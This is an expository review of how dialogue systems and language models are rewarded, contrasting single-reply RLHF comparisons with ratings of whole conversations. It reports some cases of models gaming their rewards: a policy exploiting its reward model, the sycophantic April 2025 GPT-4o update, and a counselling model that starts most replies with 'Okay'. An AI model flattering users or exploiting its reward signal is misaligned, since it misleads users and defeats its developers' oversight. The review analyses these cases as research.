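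Length may not measure quality, even if it is predictable. Its correlation with ratings was 0.13, so the two share less than 2% of their variation. Walker and colleagues print excerpts from two conversations of 41 exchanges each. One user talked happily about comic books and rated the conversation 5. The other answered "I don't care" to question after question about films and rated it 1. A reward based on length would be the same for both conversations.

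Shalyminov and colleagues had already tried length as a training target, since every conversation has a length but many have no rating. They trained two programs to choose between possible responses, one using conversation length and the other using ratings. With equal amounts of data, the program trained on length chose a response that a user had praised over a random one 82% of the time, compared with 85% for the program trained on ratings. With more data, the program trained on length reached 87%. But this is an easy test, because a random response often has nothing to do with the conversation. It doesn't show whether the program would choose a satisfying response over one that merely keeps the user talking.

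### What people value besides usefulness

Even in conversations with a practical purpose, people care about more than the result. In *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2022) tried to measure how much more. They took 40 conversations in which one person recommended films to another, and paid 32 workers who had not taken part to judge the recommender as if it were a system. Five workers rated each conversation.

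The workers first rated three of the recommender's replies for relevance and interestingness. Then they rated the whole conversation on four qualities and gave an overall impression from 1 to 5. Task completion meant that the user finally accepted a suggestion, and efficiency meant that the recommender made a suitable one within the first three exchanges. Interest arousal meant that the recommender tried to interest the user in something unfamiliar.

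| Ratings used to predict the overall impression | R-squared |
|---|---|
| Interestingness of three replies | 26% |
| Relevance of three replies | 57% |
| Efficiency | 33% |
| Understanding | 63% |
| Task completion | 69% |
| Interest arousal | 70% |
| Relevance and task completion | 76% |
| All four ratings of the whole conversation | 83% |
| All six ratings | 84% |

Relevance and task completion, the two measures of usefulness, explain 76% of the variation, and the other four ratings add eight percentage points. Efficiency matters little. Workers were satisfied with 64% of the conversations they considered inefficient, and some explained that a good suggestion at the end had made up for the earlier ones.

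These figures are much higher than PARADISE's, partly because the same worker gave both the ratings and the overall impression, so a general liking for the conversation could raise both. The workers also disagreed with each other, and Siro and colleagues couldn't classify the overall impression of eight of the 40 conversations as clearly satisfactory or unsatisfactory.

### Language models as judges of satisfaction

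A language model can estimate satisfaction from the text of a conversation. In SPUR, a method Lin and colleagues published in 2024, a language model uses conversations that users have rated to write two lists of criteria, one for satisfaction and one for dissatisfaction. The model then checks new conversations against both lists. Developers can read these criteria, unlike the weights of a neural network.

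General criteria don't allow for differences between people, so in *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how a particular person would rate a particular reply. In their data, 115 Chinese speakers used an AI assistant to plan recipes, gifts, trips and ways to learn a skill. Each task came with a short background, but participants followed their own needs and preferences. After each conversation, they rated every reply from 1 to 5. The average rating was 4.23, and 16% of the 8,060 ratings were 3 or lower, which Wang and colleagues count as dissatisfied.

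The evaluator uses Qwen3-8B, a small language model. To predict someone's ratings for trip planning, the model first reads that person's rated conversations about the other kinds of task. It summarizes what raises a reply from a 3 to a 4, and from a 4 to a 5, for that person. It then scores each reply about the trip using the summary, the person's profile and the conversation so far.

Because language models and people use the scale differently, a final step adjusts the scores to match the person's past ratings:

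Adjusted score = F⁻¹((rank + 0.5) / n)

Here n is the number of replies being scored, and rank is a reply's position among them, starting from 0 for the worst. F⁻¹ gives the score at the same relative position in the person's past ratings. Suppose 15% of someone's past ratings are 3s, 25% are 4s and 60% are 5s. Of 20 new replies, the worst three get a 3, the next five get a 4 and the other 12 get a 5. This step assumes that people will be about as satisfied with a new kind of task as they were with earlier ones. It also needs all the replies at once, so it can't score a conversation in progress.

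Wang and colleagues tested the evaluator on 6,474 replies to 90 participants. The table's last column is F1, which combines the share of dissatisfied ratings a method finds with the share of its warnings that are correct.

| Method | Correlation with users' ratings | F1 for dissatisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, an older network trained on ratings | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Language model with simple instructions | 0.19 | 0.17 |
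| Language model with a general rubric | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Criteria in the style of SPUR | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| Same user's score for a similar past reply | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Language model with a summary of the user | 0.36 | 0.37 |

The user summary clearly improves the predictions, but they are still poor. A correlation of 0.36 explains only about 13% of the variance. If about 16% of the test ratings were dissatisfied, as in the full collection, flagging every reply as dissatisfying would give an F1 of about 0.27, which is higher than most of these methods achieve. The SPUR-style method's correlation may be low partly because it only outputs yes or no.

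Reusing the person's score for a similar past reply, without judging the new reply, gives almost as high a correlation as the full evaluator. Much of what the evaluator predicts may therefore be how strictly someone rates. Replacing Qwen3-8B with GPT-5.4-mini raised the correlation from 0.34 to 0.42 on a subset of 20 participants. Larger models might do better still, but Wang and colleagues did not test them as judges.

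Wang and colleagues then used the Qwen3-8B evaluator to compare seven other language models, which each wrote a new reply at the same 300 points in the recorded conversations. Kimi K2.6 had the highest average predicted satisfaction at 4.81, GPT-5.5 had 4.69, and MiniMax M2.7 had the lowest at 4.43. The participants never saw these replies. If the evaluator consistently gives higher scores to one model's style of writing, averaging won't correct for it. The researchers recommend the benchmark only as an initial screening before a study with real users.

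### A few decisive turns or the whole conversation

Wang and colleagues rated individual replies because they believe that a few key turns can decide how satisfied someone is, and that a score for the whole conversation dilutes them. Suppose an assistant gives nine excellent replies about a trip, each rated 5, and one reply, rated 1, that sends the traveller to a hotel that has closed. The average is 4.6, which hides the problem.

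Averaging the turn ratings hides a problem with the hotel, but a traveller who rates the whole conversation can give it a 1 because of that problem. Wang and colleagues report no overall ratings from the same participants, so we can't tell from their results whether a few turns decide satisfaction. In the Alexa study's printed example, giving failed turns more weight changed the average only slightly.

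Siro and colleagues' results support rating the whole conversation. Their workers' ratings of the three replies explained 58% of the variation in overall impressions, while ratings of the whole conversation explained 83%. Adding the reply ratings raised this by only two percentage points. Some problems also appear only across several turns. For example, workers disliked a recommender that kept repeating itself, even if its suggestions were good.

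However, the comparison favours ratings of the whole conversation, because workers rated only three replies from each conversation and judged its general qualities together with their overall impression. A developer who wants to know which reply to fix still needs ratings of individual replies, but adding these up may miss problems like repetition.

Predicting ratings of whole conversations isn't easy for language models either. Wang and colleagues also tested their approach on 584 conversations from another collection, in which users rated each conversation once. The best version's predictions had a correlation of 0.28 with users' ratings, compared with 0.16 for a language model given a simple instruction. This collection had different tasks and no user profiles, so the results don't show whether ratings of replies or of whole conversations are easier to predict.

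### Judging a transcript and taking part

A language model judging a transcript can detect missing prices or an ignored request, but it may lack information about what the user expected. Wang and colleagues found that their evaluator's output often cited a lack of detail when the user's main complaint was something else. In one case, a user rated a reply about an anniversary present 2 because it didn't meet the request. The evaluator predicted a 3, but its criticism was that the reply neglected the user's wishes about travel and language learning, which came from other tasks.

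A judge can also be right when the participant is wrong. For example, a traveller may be delighted with a plan that includes a closed hotel. If a model checks the hotel and gives the plan a low score, that score is a more accurate measure of the plan's quality than the traveller's rating, but a poor prediction of that rating.

A judge that agrees closely with experts who read a conversation may still disagree with the user who had it, so a developer who tests a judge should decide whose ratings it is supposed to predict. The model that Liang and colleagues built for the Alexa Prize agreed with experts on 89% of pairs, but those experts disagreed with the users' own ratings on about a third of pairs.

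## What does RLHF rate instead, and what was lost and gained?

In standard RLHF, people compare replies to the same conversation so far, and the language model learns to write the kind of reply they prefer. Nobody scores the finished conversation. Comparing replies works for almost any request, even without an answer key. But the model isn't rewarded for a reply whose benefit only appears later, unless the raters foresee it.

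In 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a detailed account of using RLHF to train a general-purpose assistant. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's InstructGPT. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes Anthropic's assistant.

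### From comparisons to a reward

A language model first learns to predict the next word in text from the internet, which doesn't by itself make it good at doing what people ask. OpenAI started with such a model, GPT-3, and hired about 40 contractors to help improve it in three steps.

1. Contractors wrote good replies to about 13,000 prompts (a prompt is the text the model has to respond to), and GPT-3 learned to imitate them.
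2. Contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's replies to each of about 33,000 prompts. From these rankings, a second network, the reward model, learned to give any reply a score.
3. The language model wrote replies to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring replies more likely.

A ranking of four replies contains six comparisons between pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. The reward model treats each comparison as a matter of probability:

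P(y₁ preferred) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here x is the prompt, including any earlier conversation, y₁ and y₂ are two replies, and r is the reward model's score. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the difference between the two scores into a probability. If the replies score 2 and 1, the first has a σ(1) ≈ 73% chance of being preferred. If they score the same, the chance is 50%.

Training adjusts the scores to make the contractors' actual choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, it tries to reduce

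Loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred reply) − r(x, rejected reply))

If the first reply scores 2 and the second scores 1, the loss is 0.31 when the contractor preferred the first and 1.31 when the contractor preferred the second. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding 100 to all of them would not change the loss. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that replies written by contractors averaged zero.

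In the third step, the model doesn't just try to get the highest score. It also pays a penalty for drifting away from the model it started as:

Reward = r(x, y) − β × log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

π(y | x) is the probability that the model now gives to reply y, and π₀(y | x) is the probability that the starting model gave it. OpenAI set β, the strength of the penalty, to 0.02. Suppose training has made a reply e²⁰ times more probable. That is a factor of about 485 million, but a reply has many words, and small changes to each of them multiply. The penalty is then 0.02 × 20 = 0.4, so the reply is worth favouring this strongly only if it scores well above the alternatives.

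The penalty is needed because a reward model makes mistakes that a language model can learn to exploit, just as a dialogue system could exploit an estimator of Interaction Quality. Bai and colleagues tested for this by splitting their comparisons in half and training a reward model on each half. They then trained a language model to score highly on one reward model and scored it with the other, a check missing from Ultes's 2019 simulations. The two scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other. Anthropic's penalty was only a twentieth as strong as OpenAI's, though, and Bai and colleagues thought it might be unnecessary.

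RLHF made a large difference. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's replies to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They preferred InstructGPT's replies to the full-sized GPT-3's even when InstructGPT had less than a hundredth as many parameters (the numbers a network adjusts in training).

### One reply, then the end

ELVIS could learn how to open a call from a score at the end because the value of each move included the value of what followed. Standard RLHF drops that later value, leaving only the immediate reward from the equation for U. In OpenAI's training, the model receives a random prompt, writes a reply and gets a reward, and then the episode ends. Ouyang and colleagues call this a "bandit" environment, after the slot machine, where each pull of the lever is a separate bet. The model still chooses many words in a row, and reinforcement learning divides the credit among them,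 but the episode doesn't include what the person says next.

This is true even when the prompt contains a long conversation. Anthropic's prompts could have several turns, always ending with the person's latest message. The reward model took all of them as input but learned to score only the final reply, and the language model wrote only that reply. So a model can learn to use earlier messages, for example by not suggesting a steakhouse to someone who said they were vegetarian, but it can't learn from experience how its reply affects the rest of the conversation.

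Like the systems that DARPA tested on recordings, Anthropic's model had to continue conversations it had not started, because other models had written the earlier replies in its prompts. When people later talked with it, it had to build on its own earlier replies. People reported a significantly smaller improvement than the reward model had predicted, and Bai and colleagues traced a substantial part of the gap to this mismatch.

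### What happened to each part of the older method

The table compares the two accounts from 2022 with the practices of dialogue-systems researchers.

| | Dialogue systems | Standard RLHF | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What people rate | A whole call, or each exchange | Replies to the same conversation so far | Changed | Bai and colleagues |
| Who rates | Callers or outside raters | People in the chat (Anthropic) or outside readers (OpenAI) | Kept | Bai and colleagues; Ouyang and colleagues |
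| Type of rating | Usually a score on a scale | A choice or a ranking | Changed | Ouyang and colleagues |
| Task success | Recorded separately | Recorded for evaluation, but not a separate part of the reward | Dropped from the reward | Ouyang and colleagues |
| Effort | Turns, time and repairs | No count of turns or time in the reward | Dropped | Bai and colleagues |
| Weights | Estimated from ratings, or set by designers | Learned inside the reward model | Changed | Ouyang and colleagues |
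| Planning across turns | Rewards added up over the call | One reward for one reply | Dropped | Ouyang and colleagues; Bai and colleagues |

The two companies differed most in who did the rating. Anthropic's workers held their own conversations with the assistant. At each turn they chose the better of two replies and continued from it, making about four comparisons per conversation. OpenAI's contractors read requests that customers had submitted and had to work out what each customer wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the contractors may have misread some requests, a difficulty that outside raters also had with calls to Let's Go.

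However, people who take part in a conversation can still judge it badly. A caller may hang up satisfied with the wrong departure time, but will find out when they try to catch the train. Anthropic's workers made up their requests, so a wrong answer usually had no consequences for them, and Bai and colleagues did not expect them to check many facts. The workers often preferred replies with web links that didn't work.

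Comparisons leave out how good a reply is in absolute terms. If both replies are useless, one still ranks higher, and the data don't show that the person got no help. OpenAI's contractors also rated each reply's overall quality from 1 to 7 and marked whether it failed to do the task. But the reward model learned only from the rankings, so task success affected the reward only as far as it affected a contractor's preference.

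On the other hand, when raters compare replies, the same person judges both, with the same task and the same history, so it doesn't matter if that person is strict or the task is hard. Comparing replies may also avoid mistakes like the positive weight that ELVIS's formula gave to rejections, because someone who sees two replies to the same garbled request can judge directly whether admitting confusion is better than guessing.

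RLHF returned to PARADISE's practice of deriving the reward from people's judgements instead of a designer's assumptions. But PARADISE produced a handful of weights that a designer could read and question, while OpenAI's reward model had six billion parameters, and a designer can't tell from any of them how much correctness counts compared with brevity.

RLHF ratings leave out almost all of the user's effort. A contractor could mark down a rambling reply, and OpenAI's instructions for its final evaluations encouraged this. But a contractor who sees only one reply can't count the corrections it will lead to. If the user needs three more turns to correct a wrong guess, the rating doesn't reflect those turns.

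### A guess or a question

Suppose someone in Britain asks an assistant for the last train to Newport. There is a Newport in Wales and another in Essex. The assistant can guess Wales and give a time, or ask which one the person means. Suppose also that 60% of people who ask this want Wales. This number and the others in the example are invented.

An annotator sees the request and both replies. The guess looks complete, while the question contains no train at all. Say the reward model, having learned from many such choices, gives these scores:

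Guess: r = 1.0

Question: r = 0.0

By the formula above, 73% of annotators would prefer the guess. Standard RLHF maximises this score, so the model learns to guess.

Now suppose people rate the conversation once it is over. They give it 10 out of 10 if they get the right train immediately, 9 if they first have to answer a question, and 3 if they get a train to the wrong Newport and have to correct the assistant. The expected ratings are

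Guess: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 3 = 7.2

Question: 1.0 × 9 = 9.0

A model trained on the rating of the whole conversation learns to ask. (The two sets of numbers are on different scales, but only their order matters here.) But if more than six in seven people meant Wales, guessing would have the higher expected rating, because the question's annoyance to most people would outweigh its help to the rest.

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this is why language models so often answer ambiguous requests without asking what the user meant. They show GPT-4 and Gemini each answering for one meaning of "football" without asking which was intended. They did not measure whether annotators are biased against clarifying questions. OpenAI did not instruct its contractors to be biased against them, and its instructions for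 the final evaluations listed asking for clarification among the helpful ways to respond to a confusing instruction.

OpenAI's data may also have discouraged questions because Ouyang and colleagues told contractors to skip requests when the task was very unclear. Those are the requests most often best answered with a question. Contractors marked only about 8% of the remaining reward model prompts as ambiguous. In AmbigQA, a dataset that Zhang and colleagues used, annotators looked for every possible reading of real Google queries and judged about 56% of them ambiguous. The two groups had different prompts and instructions, but the gap suggests people easily miss an ambiguity unless they search for it.

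Zhang and colleagues propose judging a reply one turn later. Simulated users answer the assistant's question, the assistant responds to each, and the question's score is the share of users who get the answer they wanted. If there are two users and each means a different Newport, guessing Wales scores 0.5 and asking which Newport scores 1.0. Asking "Which day?" doesn't reveal which Newport the user means, so it also scores 0.5 at best. Ties go to the direct answer, so that the model doesn't learn to ask pointless questions. Training on these judgements produced better answers than training on judgements made right after the reply.

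An annotator could have reached the same verdict without waiting for the conversation to end. Someone who notices that there are two Newports, and imagines being sent to the wrong one, would prefer the reply that asks which one the user means. Ordinary RLHF would then teach the model to ask. Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this in *Iterative Policy Optimization*. They score each reply by the total reward expected from then until the end of the conversation, if the model continues as it does now. A model that improves on this score one reply at a time also gets better over whole conversations.

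In the Newport example, that means scoring the guess 7.2 and the question 9.0, then training as usual. If these scores are accurate, as the proof assumes, optimising one reply at a time need not be short-sighted. But in standard RLHF, the scores come from people who have to choose before they know what happens next.

### Why developers rated replies

The 2022 papers give some of the reasons. Bai and colleagues planned to train their model over several turns but noted that this would require another model to write the person's side. They already used a language model to write 369,000 of their roughly 506,000 training prompts. But that model never had to respond to the assistant, which is the hard part of simulating a user.

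They also explain that they used human feedback because they expected it to be most useful where people can easily tell what is good but would struggle to write rules for it. This applies to advice, editing and most other things people ask a chatbot for, none of which have a set correct answer as a train enquiry does. That is a good reason to replace kappa with people's judgements, but people could have judged whole conversations.

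Cost also mattered. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank several replies at once to collect comparisons faster, and they paid only one contractor for most comparisons. Researchers have since tried to move to whole conversations, but Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) say in *MUSIC* that having people compare enough long conversations is prohibitively expensive, since two conversations may differ in small ways at many points. Jiang and colleagues add that simulated users are hard to build and validate, and that a result at the end of a conversation has to be traced back to replies that affected it only indirectly.

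Another likely reason, which Ouyang and colleagues don't state, is that they took the method from earlier work on summarising texts and continuing them in a particular style. A summary has no second turn, so a single output was the obvious thing to rate. Most of OpenAI's requests were similar, and many had hardly any conversation to score. Almost half asked the model to generate a piece of text, and only 8% were chat.

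Comparing replies also produces far more data than rating whole conversations. Anthropic's first collection had 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness, from about 11,000 conversations with four comparisons each. Rating each conversation once would have produced 11,000 ratings, and the researchers would then have had to divide each rating among several replies. OpenAI's rankings contained at least 200,000 pairs before ties were removed. ELVIS was trained on 219 calls, which would be far too few for learning how to write.

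It is less clear that people compare replies more consistently than they rate conversations. OpenAI's contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their workers about 63% of the time, a level Bai and colleagues call poor. If chance agreement is 50%, these figures correspond to kappas of about 0.45 and 0.26. Two experts who compared whole Alexa Prize conversations agreed with a kappa of 0.83.

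That contrast is unfair to the reply raters, because two replies from the same model can be nearly equally good. When Amazon's raters scored Alexa, they agreed far more about single responses than about the conversation so far. To settle this, researchers would need the same people to compare replies with each other, and whole conversations with each other, from the same systems.

### What the comparisons contain

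Comparing replies has shaped the data that other developers use. Li and colleagues observe that widely used preference datasets consist mainly of single exchanges, or of pairs of conversations that are identical until the final reply. Their example is Skywork-Reward-Preference-80K, which developers have used to train several leading reward models. Anthropic's published comparisons have the same form because its workers chose between two ways of continuing one conversation.

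A reward model can still learn something about conversations from such pairs. For example, it can learn to give a final reply a lower score for contradicting what the assistant said earlier. But suppose one assistant asks for a traveller's dates, budget and destination in a single message, while another spreads these questions over five turns. No pair with a shared history contains both approaches, so the reward model never compares the quick conversation with the tedious one. It may give the fifth question a high score because the question is sensible at that point.

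The workers' choices also determine which conversations enter the data. In part of Anthropic's collection, workers tried to provoke the assistant into harmful behaviour and picked the *more* harmful reply each time, so these conversations got steadily worse. The data therefore contained few examples of an assistant responding well to a harmful request beyond the first turn. Bai and colleagues found that their models didn't learn to do this, and advised others to let workers continue from the better reply.

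### What developers say they do now

Companies publish less about how they train their current products. OpenAI gave its fullest recent account after a faulty update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update, released in April 2025, flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a process that still resembles the one from 2022. The model writes replies to a prompt, and several reward signals rate them for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like them, among other things. OpenAI chooses how much weight each signal gets but doesn't publish the weights. It also doesn't mention a signal for the quality of a whole conversation, so outsiders can't tell whether it has one. Before a release, OpenAI also tries the model on a small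 number of users and looks at their "usage patterns", which could reflect more than one reply. This helps OpenAI decide whether to launch the model, but it isn't a reward in the training it describes.

The April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This brought back ratings from the person who made the request, which InstructGPT had given up. But each rating was still for a single reply, and OpenAI believes the new reward helped weaken the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

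Asking people to rate the whole conversation might not have prevented this. The users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it, and someone who enjoys flattery in one reply may enjoy it throughout a conversation. Rating more than a single reply helps only if people give the rating late enough to have discovered that the advice was bad.

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) report in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* that developers now routinely use rewards that a program can verify, such as whether a mathematical answer is right or code passes its tests. In effect, task success has returned to the reward for tasks whose results can be checked automatically. Jiang and colleagues note that coding and web agents can also train over many steps, because the computer responds to each action and no simulated person is needed. For conversation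 with people, they say, the most widely used RLHF tools still train one reply at a time.

When a reply can't be verified, developers score it using either written criteria applied by a language model or the older kind of reward model. Baldo and colleagues, mostly at the health company Sword Health, trained a counselling assistant with a reward model based on psychologists' preferences. The reward model scores the next reply based on the conversation with the patient. When they trained on this score alone, it kept rising while results on a separate counselling test got worse. The share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost zero to about 60%.

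Baldo and colleagues note that there is nothing wrong with starting a reply that way. A psychologist comparing two replies would have little reason to object to it. It becomes a fault only when most replies do it, which can't be detected by scoring one reply at a time. The model still exploited the reward model when it was trained over several turns with a simulated patient, so the length of the conversation was not the only problem.

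## Does training on whole conversations improve language models?

Several studies since 2024 have found that language models do better in conversations when their training looks beyond the next reply. Most of these studies measured the improvement with simulated users, though, and researchers use "multi-turn" for any of three changes to the way a model trains:

- The reward model reads the earlier conversation before it scores a reply. Standard RLHF already worked this way in 2022.
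- The language model trains on conversations that it conducts itself, so it has to continue from its own earlier replies and can learn what they lead to.
- The reward comes from one judgement of the whole conversation, as it did for ELVIS.

A developer can make one of these changes without the others. For example, a model could hold a ten-turn conversation while a reward model scores each reply separately.

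### Choosing between two lessons

In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024) made all three changes. They trained a language model to teach. A second model played a student who learned best in a particular way, such as from lectures or hands-on activities, and the teacher had to find out which. Despite the study's title, the lessons were judged by Gemini Ultra, a larger language model from Google, and not by people. It compared two complete lessons on the same topic and chose the better one, using written criteria such as whether the teacher encouraged questions.

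The teacher then learned by competing with itself. It taught the same topic twice, and a model trained on Gemini's choices predicted which lesson Gemini would prefer. In simplified form, the value of a reply is

Value = P(the finished lesson beats another by the same teacher) − α × drift

P is averaged over the ways the lesson might continue. The other lesson starts from the beginning, so the two may have no replies in common. The teacher can therefore learn that a brisk lesson is better than a long-winded one. The last term is a penalty for moving away from the starting model, as in standard RLHF.

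Lang and colleagues also trained teachers on comparisons between two replies at the same point in a lesson. In comparisons judged by Gemini, the teacher trained on whole lessons beat these teachers 72% of the time when both had 770 million parameters, and more than 90% of the time when both had 3 billion. A simpler version, trained with an ordinary reward model for whole lessons instead of by competing with itself, won 55% of the time at the smaller size and 82% at the larger.

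These are large gains, but Gemini was used both to set the goal and to grade the results, so they don't show that a real student would have learned more. The experiment shows that a model can learn to score well with a judge of whole conversations, and that comparisons between replies are a poor substitute for that judge.

In another version, Lang and colleagues continued the lesson from each of the two replies and compared the finished lessons. The teacher trained on these comparisons was no better than the one trained on immediate comparisons. They suspect that the comparisons of finished lessons went out of date, because they depended on how the teacher would continue the lesson and the teacher kept changing during training.

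In a second task, a model played a car dealer. The researchers trained it either directly on the price or on which of two sales conversations was better, which they calculated from the prices. Both methods led to similarly high prices (58.4 for training on the price and 58.6 for training on the choices, on the researchers' scale), so little information seems to be lost when a judge only picks the better conversation. However, people's choices would be less reliable than these calculated ones.

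### Writing the comparisons automatically

People take a long time to compare whole conversations, so in *MUSIC* Li and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro write pairs in which one conversation was deliberately worse. The model played both the user and the assistant, and continued the same opening in two ways for up to five turns. In the worse continuation, it replaced each of the user's requests with a related but different one and answered that instead, so every reply slightly missed what the user had asked. Li and colleagues then trained a reward model on 31,000 of these pairs and 73,000 ordinary ones.

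They used the reward model to choose replies, not to train a language model. At each of three turns, an assistant wrote two, four or eight possible replies, and the reward model chose which one to continue from. Gemini judged the resulting conversations better than those chosen by a reward model trained only on ordinary pairs, and the advantage generally grew with the number of replies to choose from. On a standard test of reward models, which consists mostly of single replies, accuracy also rose slightly, from 85.7% to 87.2%.

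However, the pairs contain only one kind of fault, and it occurs in every reply, so a reward model could learn to detect it without modeling how the replies fit together. Gemini also wrote the training pairs, simulated the user in the test and judged the outcome, so the result may partly reflect Gemini's preferences.

### Scoring a reply by what comes after it

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, kept a separate reward for each reply but based it on the turns that follow. They trained Llama 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, to help with documents, computer code and maths problems. After each possible reply, the model continued the conversation with a simulated user, usually for only a turn or two to save computing. The reply's reward is the average score of these continued conversations:

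Score = task success − min(λ × length, 1) + interactivity

Length is the amount of text the user has to read and write, and λ sets the penalty for it, up to a maximum of 1. Interactivity is a rating from 0 to 1 given by a language model. The researchers chose these weights themselves, unlike the weights in a PARADISE formula.

One example in the CollabLLM paper resembles the choice between guessing and asking about Newport. A simulated user wants a program that splits a text file into words. The original model writes one immediately, but it also removes common words, which the user didn't want. CollabLLM, the trained model, first asks about details like this. A judge that rated only the helpfulness of each reply scored the finished program higher. The reward that accounted for later turns gave the questions a higher score, because they led to a program that passed every test.

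The table compares CollabLLM with the original model, with and without an instruction to ask questions. All the conversations are with simulated users.

| | Original model | Told to ask questions | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems solved | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Programs that passed the tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Similarity to the target document (BLEU) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
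| Interactivity when writing documents | 46 | 62 | 92 |

Task success improved by only a few points. Interactivity rose far more, but the reward included it. In the most useful comparison, a model trained on the same score without accounting for later turns did worse at writing documents, which suggests that those turns contain useful information, at least about simulated users.

CollabLLM also learned to ask more unnecessary questions. On a separate set of questions, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, compared with 16% for the original model, but also on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%. As in the Newport example, whether that is an improvement depends on how often people's requests are ambiguous.

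### What participants thought

Wu and colleagues then had 201 people write a blog post, story or personal statement with one of the three assistants. Participants talked with it for at least eight turns. Every three turns they rated the interaction so far on a scale of 1 to 10, and at the end they rated the whole interaction and the finished document.

| | Original model | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|
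| Rated the document very good (9–10) | 39.3% | 56.9% |
| Found the assistant highly engaging | 42.6% | 63.8% |

Ratings of the original model fell between the sixth and ninth turns, while ratings of CollabLLM rose during the conversation. People finished 10.4% faster with CollabLLM than with the original model and 15.6% faster than with the model told to ask questions, which often asked unnecessary ones.

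Wu and colleagues report that CollabLLM raised user satisfaction by 17.6%. This matches the gap between 39.3% and 56.9% in the table, so it appears to be the difference in the share of people who thought their document was very good, not a measure of satisfaction with the conversation. The percentages fit groups of 61 and 58 people. With groups that small, the difference in document ratings is about twice its standard error, and the difference in engagement is about 2.4 times its standard error. Both differences are probably real, but their size is uncertain.

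The participants' ratings are the best evidence in these studies that practice with simulated users can produce a model that real people prefer. The ratings don't show how much looking ahead contributed, because no participant used a model trained on the same tasks with immediate rewards.

### Learning from how conversations turn out

Looking ahead in this way requires a simulated user during training. Jiang and colleagues had proved that a model can improve over whole conversations one reply at a time. They replaced the simulated user with a scoring model that predicts how a conversation will turn out. A company would release its language model, record conversations and their results, and train the scoring model on them. It would then use the scoring model as the reward in ordinary RLHF, release the improved language model, and repeat the process. The new conversations in each round keep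 the predictions from going too far out of date.

Jiang and colleagues tested four rounds on six negotiation games, with 400 conversations per round and a language model as the other party. An agreement counted for less the longer it took:

Return = 0.9^(turns − 1) × value of the deal

A deal worth 1 returns 0.81 after three turns and 0.53 after seven. The table shows average returns in scenarios not used for training.

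| Game | Original model | Trained on immediate results | Trained on predicted outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling an item | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Splitting money | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Dividing books, hats and balls | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Sharing camping supplies | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Agreeing on a job offer | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Planning a joint project | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

Training on predicted outcomes did clearly better than training on immediate results in the games with several things to trade, except the one about camping supplies. Across all six games, though, training on immediate results achieved about 60% of the improvement on average. The better negotiators proposed complete deals sooner, and in two of the games they revealed less about what they wanted and conceded minor points to gain on major ones.

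None of this means that the other party was satisfied. The seller's reward rises with the price, which the buyer wants to keep low. Jiang and colleagues suggest tracking purchases when a company tries the method with real customers. The model would then learn from real people's behaviour, but it would get the same reward whether or not the customer later regretted the purchase.

### Requests that arrive in pieces

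People often explain what they want bit by bit. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Laban and colleagues in which models' performance dropped by 39% when a complete request was split over several turns. The models often answered before they had enough information and then failed to recover.

To find out why, Chen and colleagues collected wrong answers to problems that the models could usually solve when given all the information at once. Using GPT-4o to classify these errors, they traced roughly 70% to 90% of them to the models' earlier replies. The models kept building on their first attempts even after new information had made those attempts wrong.

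In *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to stop models from making those first attempts. They trained models on maths and programming problems that arrived in up to five pieces. At the end of each conversation, a model received 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. In a tenth of the conversations, the researchers withheld some of the pieces and gave the model 1 for declining to answer. They began with complete problems and split problems into more pieces as the model improved, because a model learns little from problems it almost never solves.

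With this training, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on maths problems given in pieces rose from 72.8% to 82.2%. Across maths, programming and two other kinds of task, its performance on requests given in pieces rose from 63% to 75% of its performance on complete requests. It also recognised 73% of the problems that it couldn't solve yet, up from 34%. When the model was instead trained to imitate Gemini 2.5 Pro, its performance on requests given in pieces stayed at 63% of its performance on complete requests.

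Rewarding the model for declining could easily have harmed its performance, because declining is easier than solving a problem and both earned one point. When Li, Chen and colleagues withheld pieces of the request in half of the conversations with a smaller model, it learned to recognise 93% of the unsolvable problems, but its performance on requests given in pieces fell to 27% of its performance on complete ones.

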